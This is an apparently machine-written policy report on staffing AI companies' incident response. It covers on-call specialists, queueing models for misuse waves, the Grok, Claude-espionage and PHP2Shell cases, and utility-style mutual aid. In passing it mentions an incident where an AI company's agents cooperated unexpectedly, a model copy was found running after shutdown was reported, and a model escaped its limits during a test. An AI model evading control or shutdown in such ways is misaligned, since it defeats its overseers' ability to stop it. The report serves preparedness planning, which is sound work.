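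How quickly specialists must respond depends on how disruptive a pause would be. Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule, a specialist who took half an hour to respond would be starting work just as the run stopped. To help clear the alert in time, the specialist would have to respond within about five minutes, which, as Great Circle describes, would more or less confine them to home.

The company could instead let the analysts pause the run and leave the specialists asleep until morning. In the earlier example of two serious alerts a week, responders who cleared half of the false ones in time still paused about 47 harmless runs a year. If they cleared none, that number would double, so letting the specialists sleep would cost up to $4.7 million more a year at $100,000 a pause. A large developer might well pay that to keep its few specialists rested and willing to stay. The calculation doesn't apply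 to a public service with essential customers or to an incident that continues after the halt. In those cases, somebody has to wake the specialist.

Responders in another country could take over some of the night work, but they may not have the access they need. A company may restrict an unreleased model and the records of its reasoning to a short list of staff, and export or privacy laws may add further limits. In a 2025 survey report, Crowley expects security centers to face more questions about who can see data and from which country. AI companies have said little publicly about what responders abroad may see, so it is unclear how often such rules leave a gap in the roster.

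Stopping a research run requires much less access than interpreting it. An office in another time zone could have permission to stop runs without being able to copy the model or read its reasoning. Its staff would stop a suspicious run while the specialists are off duty, and the specialists would examine it when they return to work.

A company can also train more people to do the interpreting. Google uses an exercise called the Wheel of Misfortune to improve engineers' troubleshooting skills and knowledge of a service. An AI company could give security analysts the logs from an old incident and ask when they would have called a specialist. The analysts might learn to recognize the cases they shouldn't close on their own, though the exercise wouldn't make them alignment researchers.

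### The dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team

Reorganizations can weaken a roster even if nobody leaves the company. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team had assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. According to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), the newspaper said senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risks.

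OpenAI denies that it disbanded its preparedness team. It said its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Engadget corrected its story, *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), and the only change it now reports is that Dylan Scandinaro no longer leads the team. The *Financial Times* had not withdrawn its report when OpenAI issued its denial.

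Critics saw the reported change as a retreat from safety. Jan Leike, who led an earlier OpenAI safety team and resigned in 2024, told the *Financial Times* that the company was neglecting safety in favor of "shiny products". TNW argued that no single team now had the whole picture, and that nobody outside the company knew who would make the decision when a model reached a dangerous level. It also gave the case for spreading the work out, which is that specialists who sit with the engineers can influence what they build, while warnings can be filed and forgotten in a central team.

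Night cover depends less on whether the team still exists than on whether the same people still answer pages. OpenAI has not said whether members of the Preparedness team were on call, and nobody appears to have lost a job in the reported change. Moving specialists into other teams might improve the response if they teach their new colleagues what to look for. The move could also weaken the response if a new manager won't release them for on-call weeks, or if they lose access to the models they used to study.

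Departures do more certain damage to expert cover. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety, left in July, and TNW's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* cites an Axios report that several senior alignment staff had also left. Such people may be the ones a responder calls when nobody else on the escalation list can decide. Because OpenAI had a new head of safety and its Preparedness lead had moved to another job, any list it drew up in June would have needed correcting by August. After every reorganization or senior departure, a company could send a test page to everyone on the roster at night that same week, and replace anyone who no longer has the access or authority their place on it requires.

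## How many more responders does a wave of misuse take?

A company with a rested specialist in every role can still be overwhelmed when ten times the usual number of cases arrives. Adding reviewers helps in a misuse wave, but the number needed depends on how fast cases arrive and how long each one takes, and the company can change both.

### Three waves

Around January 2026, people on the social network X used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to produce sexualized images of real women and children. In 2025, hackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to break into companies and government bodies. In the PHP2Shell emergency of October 2026, attackers targeted ordinary software rather than misusing one particular model. The emergency involved two flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites. Researchers had used AI to help turn the flaws into working attacks, and some of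 the attackers also used AI to write their tools. The case is a useful comparison because Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for many websites, counted the attempts as they grew.

| | Grok images | Espionage with Claude | PHP2Shell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed and scale | Thousands of images an hour | About 30 target organizations | Thousands of attempts in ten hours, then tens of thousands in 45 minutes |
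| First restriction | Weeks after the images became notorious | Account bans during a ten-day investigation | Traffic filters 12 hours after the leak |
| Who did the work | Staff at X and xAI | A threat intelligence team | A few PHP developers, then website administrators worldwide |
| What relieved the pressure | Limits on who could make images, then on which images | Banning the accounts | Filters and closed websites, then a fix |

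The restrictions on Grok came late and had gaps. Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune* on January 9 that xAI had limited image generation to paying subscribers. By then the images had been notorious for weeks, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026), and the separate Grok app still generated images for free users. Five days later, X announced that it had blocked all users, including subscribers, from using the Grok account to edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). The next day, the Washington Times (2026) cited multiple reports that the block was not yet working.

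A lot of work remained after the restrictions. ForkLog's *xAI Restricts Explicit Image Generation on X via Grok* (2026) reports that X's safety team said it was removing child sexual abuse material, dealing with users who had broken the rules and reporting people to law enforcement. But a block that works avoids the far bigger job of reviewing every image as it appears. If 3,000 images appeared each hour and each took one minute to review, that job would need 50 reviewers working at all times, which would require a staff of about 255.

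The espionage campaign produced fewer cases, but each took much more investigation. SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) reports that the hackers had Claude do 80–90% of the work of each intrusion. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) credits the response to Threat Intelligence, a dedicated team that investigates misuse. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and spent about ten days establishing its extent, banning accounts as it identified them and notifying the affected organizations. Forty general reviewers would probably not have shortened those ten days much, because the hard part was recognizing which accounts belonged to the same operation. Limiting all Claude Code users would have been quick, but it would have restricted a great many programmers to stop one group.

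PHP2Shell grew the fastest. The flaws' identification numbers began circulating online at about 15:00 UTC on Tuesday, October 20, two days before the planned release of a fix, according to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). By 03:02 the next morning, Cloudflare had rules in place to filter out attacks, according to Krebs's *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today* (2026). The fix came out a day early, at 13:40, about 22 hours and 40 minutes after the leak.

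*PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reproduces counts from Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince. The company saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the public announcement, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it, hundreds of thousands within two hours, and eventually millions. On the most cautious reading of these round numbers, the hourly rate rose thirteenfold in under an hour. Calling in more responders could not keep up with that, so software has to block most attempts while people work on the cause.

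Very few people could work on PHP's emergency fixes. Daniel Scherzer, a developer, submitted them at 6:30 in the morning after four hours' sleep, according to PHP Architect's *The PHP Podcast 2026.10.22* (2026). EconoTimes' *PHP’s Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (2026) reports that a volunteer, Ondřej Surý, then prepared the packages for administrators to install.

### Did restrictions buy more time than extra staff?

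Until the fix came out, most administrators could only filter traffic or close their sites. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, shut down several systems until it could patch them safely (Alion, 2026, *PHP2Shell漏洞衝擊 維基媒體預防性下線部分系統、Wikipedia一度無法存取*). The BBC temporarily limited access to its site. McElroy (2026) reports in *UK orders dozens of official websites offline after flaw warnings* that local authorities also hurried to protect their services.

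Wikimedia marked its emergency maintenance complete at 00:30 UTC on October 22, according to EconoTimes' *Wikipedia Outage Reports Top 3,000 During Wikimedia Security Work* (2026). That was nearly 11 hours after the fix appeared. During that time, nobody could attack the systems Wikimedia had closed, no matter how few engineers it had.

More developers could hardly have helped during the 22 hours and 40 minutes after the leak, because only a small team knew the core of PHP well enough. Once the wave had begun, the restrictions did more than extra staff could have. More developers might have helped much earlier, before the wave. The PHP Foundation writes that a developer found the first signs of one of the flaws in 2024, but that work on a fix stopped and started for months. It blames a lack of resources and a security team that needed consensus but could not agree on any of several imperfect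 fixes. The team is now moving to majority decisions.

It is hard to say how much harm the closures prevented. Officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan had seen no successful attack by October 22, and the vice-president of Germany's cybersecurity agency told Politico that the flaws were harder to exploit than his agency had expected. Many sites that stayed open were therefore also unharmed. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*, concluded on October 30 that a wave of mass hacking had largely been averted. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, later asked whether the security industry had overreacted.

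Closing sites was still reasonable given what people knew at the time. *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (UT Austin RSOC, 2026) reports that in July attackers had begun exploiting a flaw in WordPress, a popular publishing system, about 90 minutes after its developers released a patch. *php2shell* (Deniz, 2026) describes how a researcher took about 19 hours to break into an unpatched PHP server set up as bait.

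Reopening was not entirely safe, though. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that PHP's developers had to patch PHP2Shell again in November because the October fix was incomplete. An AI company takes the same risk if it lifts a restriction as soon as its engineers announce a fix.

Restrictions also brought relief in the Grok case, but in the espionage campaign it came from investigators. These three cases can't settle the general question, because nobody in them tried to handle a wave by adding staff alone. They suggest that a broad restriction works well when many people misuse one feature or exploit one flaw, but poorly when a few skilled attackers are hidden among honest customers.

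The value of the time gained also depends on preparation. Deniz's team secured more than 300 websites within 24 hours, about five minutes per site, because it already had a list of which servers ran which version of PHP and an automatic way to upgrade them. Deniz is promoting the tool that did this, but a researcher at the security firm Detectify made the same point in *Hundreds of websites taken offline as concern grows over two PHP vulnerabilities* (Greig, 2026). The researcher said that organizations that knew where all their PHP was running faced an afternoon of updates, while those that didn't had to worry about servers they had forgotten. OpenAI had a similar problem in July, when it found another running copy of a model six days after reporting that all copies had been shut down.

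### A queue with invented numbers

Suppose flagged accounts arrive at random and each takes a responder 20 minutes on average. The figures in this example are invented. On a normal day three cases arrive every hour, which is one hour of work. Two responders are enough, since each is busy only half the time. About a fifth of cases still wait more than ten minutes because they sometimes arrive close together.

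Then a wave brings 30 cases an hour. Two responders can finish only six of them, so they fall behind by 24 cases every hour.

Thirty cases make ten hours of work, which ten responders could keep up with only if none of them was ever idle. Because cases arrive at random, there are quiet spells, and the time lost in them can't be made up, so the queue would keep growing. The company needs more than ten responders, and the Erlang C formula gives the waits for any number above that. The formula comes from A. K. Erlang, a Danish mathematician who studied telephone exchanges in the early twentieth century, and call centers still use it to plan staffing.

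Let *n* be the number of responders and *a* the hours of work that arrive each hour, here 10. The chance that a new case finds everyone busy is:

chance of waiting = *Q* ÷ (*S* + *Q*)

*S* is the sum of *a*ᵏ ÷ *k*! for every whole number *k* from 0 to *n* − 1. Each term is the relative likelihood that exactly *k* responders are busy. *Q* is (*a*ⁿ ÷ *n*!) × *n* ÷ (*n* − *a*), the relative likelihood that all *n* are busy, however long the queue. With 12 responders, *S* is about 15,348 and *Q* about 12,526, so the chance of waiting is 12,526 ÷ 27,874, or 45%.

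Most of those waits are short. The chance of waiting longer than *t* minutes is the chance of waiting at all multiplied by e^(−(*n* − *a*) × *t* ÷ *s*), where *s* is the average length of a case and e is about 2.718. For a wait of more than ten minutes with 12 responders, the exponent is −(2 × 10 ÷ 20) = −1. Multiplying 45% by e^(−1), which is about 0.37, gives 16.5%.

| Responders | Cases that wait at all | Cases that wait over 10 minutes | Average wait | People needed around the clock |
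|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | The queue keeps growing | – | – | 51 |
| 11 | 68% | 41% | 14 minutes | 56 |
| 12 | 45% | 16.5% | 4 minutes | 61 |
| 13 | 29% | 6% | 2 minutes | 66 |
| 14 | 17% | 2.4% | 1 minute | 71 |

With eleven responders, the queue no longer grows without limit, and with fourteen, waiting is rare. Ten times as many cases take seven times as many responders, and waits are shorter than on a normal day because someone in a larger team is more likely to be free. This is a good reason to have responders share one queue instead of dividing them into small groups.

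The last column uses the roster formula. Staffing two seats around the clock takes about ten people, and staffing 14 takes about 71, so a company would have to hire about 61 more to be permanently ready for this wave. A single week would take fewer people. Filling 14 seats for a week takes 2,352 hours, which 40 people could cover by working five 12-hour shifts each. They would then need to rest, and would have done none of their normal work that week.

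Calling in extra responders late leaves them a backlog that takes hours to clear. If the two responders work alone for five hours, 120 cases will be waiting when help arrives. Fourteen responders finish 42 cases an hour, only 12 more than come in, so they need another ten hours to catch up.

Real waves are likely to need more people than the formula gives. The formula assumes cases arrive independently, but misuse often comes in bursts as people copy one another. It also assumes the extra responders work as fast as the regular ones. If unfamiliar work took everyone 30 minutes per case instead of 20, 15 hours of work would arrive every hour, and 14 responders would never catch up. A company that keeps reviewers in reserve should therefore time them on practice cases before relying on a number like 14.

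The number of cases also matters less than the work each one takes, as PHP's security team found. Daubois (2026), a member of the team, writes in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* that it closed 106 reports between July 1 and October 14, 2026 that were duplicates, impossible to reproduce or not vulnerabilities. That is about one a day, yet the team still had a backlog. Daubois explains that ruling out an AI-written report of a crash that doesn't reproduce takes as long as confirming a real bug.

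### Which skills does a wave call for?

The queue treats all responders as interchangeable, but a wave needs several kinds of expertise.

| Skill | Work in a wave |
|---|---|
| Abuse review | Open flagged accounts, then block or clear them |
| Threat investigation | Work out which accounts belong to the same people, and whom they have harmed |
| Engineering | Build restrictions, check that they work and remove them safely |
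| Law | Decide what the company must report, what it may keep and which countries' rules apply |
| Communications | Tell customers, victims, officials and journalists what has changed |
| Child safety | Identify abuse material and handle it lawfully |
| Biology | Judge whether questions about a pathogen are coursework or preparation for harm |

The responses to the three waves drew on most of these skills. According to the German broadcaster DW, X blocked some images only where they were illegal, which must have required lawyers as well as engineers. The PHP Foundation had several people working full time, eventually through weekends and around the clock, partly to coordinate with other organizations. Such work is easy to leave out of a staffing plan because it doesn't close any cases.

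Child-safety and biology specialists can become the bottleneck even when there are plenty of reviewers. Suppose one case in ten needs a biologist for 20 minutes. At 30 cases an hour, three would need a biologist, which is a full hour of work every hour. A single biologist would fall further behind, just as ten responders would if ten hours of work arrived every hour. The company would need two biologists on duty at all times, which takes about ten people.

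Few companies probably have ten biologists to put on shifts. General reviewers could pause suspicious accounts overnight and leave the biologists a short list for the morning, provided they can tell which cases belong on it. The biologists should write instructions for this before a wave, since they will have little time once it starts.

### What can a company do instead of adding people?

A company can reduce the number of cases or the time each one takes. The table shows how many responders it would need in the invented wave so that at most 3% of cases wait more than ten minutes. The size of each effect is also invented.

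| Measure | Assumed effect | Responders needed | Cost to legitimate users |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 cases an hour, 20 minutes each | 14 | None beyond occasional waits |
| Group related cases | Ten groups an hour, 30 minutes each | 9 | One wrong decision blocks everyone in the group |
| Limit how much each user can do | 15 cases an hour, 20 minutes each | 9 | Heavy users get less done |
| Shorten reviews | 30 cases an hour, 10 minutes each | 8 | Reviewers block more people by mistake |
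| Restrict a feature temporarily | 3 cases an hour, 20 minutes each | 4 | Everyone affected loses the feature |

Grouping probably harms honest users the least. PHP's security team already uses an AI tool to find reports that share a root cause, though Daubois stresses that a person makes every decision. Reviewers of a misuse wave could likewise group accounts that sent nearly identical requests. A group could wrongly include, say, a journalist who was testing whether the model would answer. Briefly checking each account before blocking the whole group would catch some of these mistakes, but it would use up some of the time saved.

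Usage limits work best against a few heavy users. Bloomberg notes that Grok's image tools on X were originally free with daily limits, and people still made thousands of sexualized images an hour. If 10,000 people each make five harmful images a day, a daily limit of 20 will stop none of them. A limit low enough to prevent much of this misuse would also frustrate nearly everyone who uses the tool harmlessly.

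Shorter reviews look more efficient than they are because the queue doesn't show mistakes. At 30 cases an hour, reviewers decide 720 cases a day. Suppose nine in ten flagged accounts belong to innocent people, and halving the review time raises the share of them wrongly blocked from 2% to 5%. The company would block 32 innocent people a day instead of 13. Many of them would appeal, and handling the appeals would take up part of the time saved. AI may be able to speed up reviews with less loss of accuracy.

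A temporary restriction saves the most labor but affects the most people. During the PHP emergency, the British government took 32 services offline, mostly as a precaution (Dowling, 2026, *PHP2Shell was exploited before the patch shipped*). The Netherlands switched off DigiD, its login system for public services, and Finland stopped all of its government's public-facing online services (林, 2026, *PHP脆弱性、海外では“政府サイトごと停止”も オランダの電子認証やWikipedia関連サービスなどにも影響*). Some people presumably missed deadlines or could not apply for things they needed, and the harm would have grown each day the services stayed offline.

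A restriction can also miss many of the people it is meant to stop. Limiting Grok's image tool to subscribers may have discouraged anonymous abuse, but anyone willing to pay could still use it, and free users who had only made harmless pictures lost access. The narrower block that X announced five days later restricted honest users much less, though engineers presumably needed longer to build it.

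These measures work best in sequence. In the first hour, a company could impose a broad restriction to keep the 120 cases from piling up while it calls in reviewers. Once 14 reviewers are working, engineers can replace the broad restriction with a narrow one, and the reviewers can handle the cases that still get through.

### What happens to cases that nobody has reviewed?

A shortage of responders hurts different people depending on what happens to a case while it waits. Under a rule like OpenAI's 30-minute rule, which pauses whatever responders can't clear in time, a shortage halts more work. If accounts can instead continue until someone shows they are harmful, more harm is missed.

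In the invented wave, two responders leave 576 cases a day unresolved. If one flagged account in ten is harmful, pausing all the unresolved accounts stops about 58 harmful ones and 518 innocent ones. Leaving them all active avoids disrupting the innocent accounts but lets the harmful ones continue. With 14 responders, nearly every case gets a prompt review, so it matters much less whether accounts are paused while they wait.

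A company that pauses accounts will probably notice a staff shortage sooner, because 518 customers will complain within a day. The victims of the other 58 may never find out which company's model was involved. Managers who see only complaints could conclude that the company has enough reviewers when it is in fact missing harm. They could check by having someone review a random sample of unresolved cases every day, including those the company let continue.

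A company also doesn't need the same rule for every kind of misuse. When reviewers are scarce, it could follow the cost-loss rule by pausing every account flagged for child abuse or biological weapons and letting suspected spammers continue until someone can review them.

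## Could AI companies and cloud providers lend each other experts, as electricity utilities do?

A company can reduce the work that a misuse wave creates and still run out of people, because it can't hire two biologists or a second team of investigators overnight. American electric utilities face a similar shortage after a big storm, and they borrow workers from utilities the storm missed.

### How a utility borrows crews

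Utilities arrange these loans through their trade associations. Edison Electric Institute's *Mutual Assistance* describes the network for investor-owned companies as a voluntary partnership that works through six regional groups. City-owned utilities and customer-owned cooperatives have their own networks.

A city-owned utility can ask for help before a storm arrives, once it knows that its own crews won't be enough, according to the American Public Power Association, which coordinates that network. The utility gives its best estimate of what it will need. Among cooperatives, the states that expect damage request a conference call before the storm, and needs are then compared with available crews on daily calls, as *Electric Cooperative Mutual Assistance* describes.

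Coordinators then look for crews. The American Public Power Association's *Public Power Mutual Aid Playbook* (2024) has one coordinator each for the utility, the state and the country. ARCOS's *RAMP-UP User Documentation*, the manual for a program that matches crews with outages, describes smaller events, handled by one regional group that can invite companies from outside, and larger events, open to all the groups.

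Crews often set out before landfall and wait at a safe distance, since fallen trees may block the roads later. When they arrive, the host utility gives them any safety training they need and an overview of the affected equipment, according to ASAE's *Joining Forces for Disaster Recovery*. A typical agreement between cooperatives also requires the host to provide a local liaison and give each crew a map of its area that shows where the power comes from and where to cut it off.

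Line workers can't do much until somebody has found the damage, so utilities borrow damage assessors as well as line workers, tree trimmers and call center staff. According to an industry statement carried by Megaproject during Winter Storm Fern in January 2026, assessment would take time where ice and fallen trees were worst. As power returns, the conference calls become less frequent and the host utility releases the crews, who go home or on to another utility.

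Utilities can do all this quickly because they have already settled the terms. Between investor-owned companies, the borrower usually pays the lender's costs, but no profit, from the time the crews start preparing until they return home. The borrower also accepts liability for most accidents, unless the lender was grossly negligent. The workers remain the lender's employees. The borrower requests them by trade and relies on the lender to send qualified people. Cooperatives and city-owned utilities can recover some of the cost from federal disaster funds, according to NRECA, the cooperatives' national association. AI companies have no comparable fund.

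The networks also work to keep their members reachable. The Southeastern Electric Exchange's *S.E.E. Mutual Assistance Guidelines* (2016) require an update of the members' contact list at least every three months. The list includes round-the-clock telephone numbers and, where members have them, satellite phones. Regular updates are a simple remedy for the outdated call lists that the Dutch water boards discovered during a flood.

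### Lending computer specialists

Utilities also lend each other computer security experts, through the Cyber Mutual Assistance program. This is a closer parallel for AI companies than storm repair, which is physical work on fairly standard equipment. The idea for the program came out of an earlier GridEx, the industry's large security exercise, according to ASIS International (2024). Destructive attacks on companies overseas also influenced it.

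*The ESCC's Cyber Mutual Assistance Program*, a document by the Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council, gives the program's rules as of 2017. The council is a group of chief executives who represent the industry to the federal government. To join the program, a utility signs a non-disclosure agreement and appoints a coordinator, a senior employee with technical knowledge and the authority to act for the company. After an attack, the coordinator can ask one, several, or all of the other coordinators for help. Helping is voluntary. The help is meant to be advisory and short-term, though it can include staff and equipment, and the utility that receives it repays the expenses.

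The requirement that coordinators have both knowledge and authority is sensible, because a coordinator who understood the problem but couldn't release anyone would, like the engineer in the Sunday example, have to wake a manager.

Membership has grown slowly. In 2019 the program's members served about 80% of American electricity customers and 75% of natural gas customers, according to Daily Energy Insider's *GridEx unites electric power industry, government to strengthen energy grid security training*. The Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council has since reported more than 190 member organizations, serving over 85% of customers. The United States has roughly 3,000 electric utilities, so the members must include most of the largest ones, while many small utilities, which have the fewest experts of their own, have not joined. Cost is probably not the reason, because cooperatives of any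 size can join for free, according to NRECA's *Cyber Mutual Assistance Program*.

It is much harder to tell how well the lending works. When the program turned ten in 2026, the American Public Power Association described how members request and offer help, but didn't say how many requests there had been or give an example of an attack in which borrowed experts helped. Members also get alerts about attacks on other members, briefings on new threats, and playbooks and security tools when they join. They can train together and get to know each other at two meetings a year. Members get these benefits even if no one ever lends an expert, and the benefits may be the main reason to belong. The program is therefore good evidence that companies will sign up for such an arrangement, but weak evidence that it shortens an emergency.

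### What did the latest GridEx exercise test?

GridEx takes place every two years. The eighth ran on November 18 and 19, 2025, with a discussion exercise on November 20, according to the American Public Power Association (2025). More than 370 organizations took part, up from about 250 in 2023 but roughly the same as in November 2015, when more than 360 took part.

The scenario was a coordinated attack by a hostile state. In one part, drones targeted a switchyard at a nuclear power station and a transformer station, Utility Dive (2026) reported. Many of the recommendations in the March 2026 report concerned drones and the government's rules about them. One that was closer to staffing was that the reliability coordinators, who oversee the grid across large regions, and the council of chief executives should improve their communication so that it would hold up in a large emergency, according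 to ThreatBeat's *Energy under threat, NERC says* (2026). Without good communication, two groups that both expect to coordinate a response can easily leave each other out.

Some utilities don't have enough staff to rehearse an emergency, let alone respond to one. *GridEx VIII* (Graham, 2025) describes a smaller version of the exercise for them, called GridEx-in-a-Box, with two short scenarios and ready-made events to choose from, and an even simpler set of discussion slides. The number of small and medium-sized utilities taking part rose by 70%. Graham, who is chief security officer at a power cooperative, adds that taking part can help a utility meet a requirement to test its incident plan at least every 15 months. AI companies could share a similar kit without revealing anything about their models, and a startup with one security engineer would gain more from it than a large developer.

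### Would the same arrangement work for AI companies?

Mutual aid depends on four conditions: the helpers' skills must be useful at other companies, the company receiving help must be able to trust the helpers with its secrets, companies must be willing to help one another, and an emergency must leave some of them free to do so. Utilities meet all four fairly well for storms, but AI companies meet them only for some kinds of work.

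Skills vary the most. The table relies on judgment about which staff could be useful at another AI company, because no company has published a trial of lending staff.

| Helper | Useful at another company? | What the helper would need to see |
|---|---|---|
| Security engineer | Within hours, because many attacks on ordinary software look alike | Login records and affected machines |
| Threat investigator | Within hours, and may recognize the same attackers | Suspicious accounts and their activity |
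| Abuse reviewer | After a day or so of training in the host's rules | Users' conversations |
| Biologist | Almost immediately | Selected conversations |
| Specialist in model behavior | Good at asking questions, but slow to learn what is normal for the model | Logs, records of reasoning and perhaps the model itself |

The last row matters most in a loss-of-control event, and it is the least encouraging. Still, an outsider who doesn't know the model might ask a question the host's staff had missed, such as why OpenAI's agents were cooperating on July 5. Utilities give each other this kind of advice under Cyber Mutual Assistance, and an outsider could have asked that question by telephone.

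Secrecy is a bigger obstacle to lending AI experts than to lending storm crews. A line worker learns little of competitive value from repairing another utility's poles, but a visiting AI researcher might learn how a rival trains its models or what it plans to release. A non-disclosure agreement can prohibit the researcher from repeating this information, but can't prevent it from influencing their work when they return. A company may also have no right to show users' private conversations to a competitor's reviewers.

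Utilities have ways to build some of this trust in advance. The *Public Power Cyber Incident Response Playbook* includes a sample non-disclosure agreement, so that a utility's lawyers can read it before an attack. Daily Energy Insider reported that eight utilities had sent their own security experts to work inside the industry's information-sharing center, and that the center's operator thought the visits built trust in how it protects members' information. AI companies could likewise start by sending staff to a neutral body instead of to each other.

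The comparison with utilities is weakest on the third condition, willingness. Most utilities have separate territories, so a company in Ohio loses no customers by helping one in Florida. AI companies compete for the same customers and the same few specialists. If one of them has to shut down its main model for a week, its rivals gain business, and the company might offer a job to a specialist they lend. Rivals still have a reason to help, because a disaster at one company could bring restrictions on all of them. But each company would benefit from avoiding those restrictions even if one of the others did the helping.

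Competition law adds a complication, though probably a smaller one than companies sometimes suggest. American antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrict trade, which lending an investigator to stop an attack is unlikely to do. In a 2014 policy statement, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. A 2015 law went further and protected assistance with cybersecurity threats as well as information sharing, but Congress gave it an expiry date and let it lapse for several weeks in late 2025. It is also unclear whether a model that misbehaves on its developer's own machines counts as a cybersecurity threat.

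The legal risk rises when companies discuss business. An agreement among developers to pause a type of product, or a conversation about when each will release its next model, could look like cartel behavior even if everyone's motive is safety. Companies could lower the risk by having a lawyer write the rules beforehand, limiting the conversation to the incident, and keeping sales staff out of it.

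The fourth condition is that somebody must be free to help, which can be a problem even in storms. Superstorm Sandy affected 24 states in 2012 and left as many as 10 million customers without power, according to the Edison Electric Institute. A utility's neighbors were often in trouble too, so crews had to come from farther away.

A pact to lend experts helps much less when the members' emergencies share a cause. Suppose six AI companies join, and each has an emergency in one week out of twenty. If the emergencies are unrelated, then when one company asks for help, there is a 77% chance (0.95⁵) that all five others are free and a 99.9% chance that at least three are. Now suppose that half of the emergencies come from a flaw in software that all six use. In those cases no company can spare its experts, so the pact fails at least half the time, however many companies join. The PHP2Shell emergency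 of October 2026, which began with two flaws in PHP, was of this kind.

Misuse waves may also spread between companies, because people blocked by one can try another. A model escaping its limits during a test is more likely to affect one developer at a time, as in July, but outsiders' skills transfer least to that kind of incident. Lending would probably work best during a targeted attack on one company, because security engineers and investigators from other companies can be useful quickly and aren't busy with the same attack.

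If AI companies wanted to try it, they could adapt the utilities' rules.

| Rule in Cyber Mutual Assistance | A version for AI companies |
|---|---|
| Members sign a non-disclosure agreement on joining | The same, with a limit on what the helper may work on for some months afterwards |
| Each member has a senior coordinator | A coordinator on call at night who can release a specialist without asking anyone |
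| Help is voluntary | The same, so no company may count borrowed experts in its own roster |
| Help is advisory and short-term | Visitors advise, while the host's staff type the commands and hold the decision rights |
| The borrower repays expenses | The borrower also pays something for the lender's delayed research |

The limit on later work might discourage the best specialists from volunteering. A company could avoid the limit by asking specialists to advise from a written description of the problem with the secrets removed, but somebody would have to write that description during an emergency.

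### What outside help exists already?

The AI industry has agreed to share information but not staff. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most capable models, announced in March 2025 that its members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Information can be worth more than extra staff, since OpenAI and Hugging Face discovered their link in July by comparing credentials and server names. But Hugging Face was not among the signers, and the agreement does not help victims outside the group.

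Companies turn to security firms for extra people. A firm on retainer takes a fee in advance and promises to send responders when the client calls, often within a set number of hours. Both companies brought in outside specialists in July. A retainer avoids several of the problems with mutual aid, because the firm has a duty to come, doesn't sell a rival model and routinely handles clients' secrets. But its staff know far more about intruders than about models, and its clients would all call at once if a flaw affected everyone.

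Since late 2026, a few outsiders have also been working inside the companies before anything goes wrong. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff from METR access similar to its employees'. It compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, OpenAI described agreements with METR and three other organizations that study or test AI models: Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

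### Could evaluators serve as a reserve?

In an emergency, these evaluators would have advantages that no borrowed expert has. They understand how models behave, already have access and a confidentiality agreement, and may know the model in question. A company with three specialists in a model's behavior would benefit from a fourth during an overnight incident.

Helping the company would conflict with an evaluator's job of judging it. An evaluator who recommends letting a run continue on Sunday can't credibly report on Wednesday whether that decision was wise, because even good advice would give the evaluator a stake in the outcome. The company might also come to depend on the help, which would make the evaluator reluctant to risk losing access by criticizing it. For this reason, bank examiners can demand to see a bank's books but don't help run the bank.

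Staff numbers are a problem too. If two of METR's six people at Anthropic spent a week on an incident, a third of the team would be unavailable for evaluation, just when outsiders most needed to know what was happening. METR also works at OpenAI. If both companies planned to call on it, an emergency that hit both would require the same small organization to help both at once, while holding confidential knowledge of each.

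A limited role seems compatible with evaluators' independence. They could answer factual questions, such as whether they had seen the behavior before, and raise concerns at any time. The company would put their answers and concerns in writing, so that its own staff remained responsible for the decision. Evaluators shouldn't vote on whether a run continues, repair anything or command the response. If one did get drawn into the work, an evaluator from another organization could write the later report.

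In an extreme case where a model is out of control, anybody who can help surely should, including the evaluators. But a company that expects such a case can hire more specialists or pay a separate group of outsiders to be on call, whereas it can't easily replace the public's trust in its evaluators. It would lose little by paging the evaluators as observers from the start. They would then see what the responders knew at each hour, which OpenAI's report on the July incident leaves out.

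### Would it help to exchange plans beforehand?

Lending people is only one way for companies to cooperate, and perhaps not the first to try. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that developers' safety policies concentrate on preventing disasters and neglect how companies, governments and others would respond together if prevention failed. Each company has its own triggers for action but doesn't know what the others would do when theirs were met, so the important conversations would first take place during a crisis.

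Mengesha blames incentives for this gap. Everyone benefits from better preparation, but whoever slows development or pays for standby staff bears the cost. Uncertainty makes the problem worse. In climate cooperation experiments the paper cites, people invested much less in avoiding a catastrophe when they didn't know exactly where the danger point lay, even though they wanted the group to succeed. Mengesha's explanation is that people who doubt others will act see less reason to act themselves.

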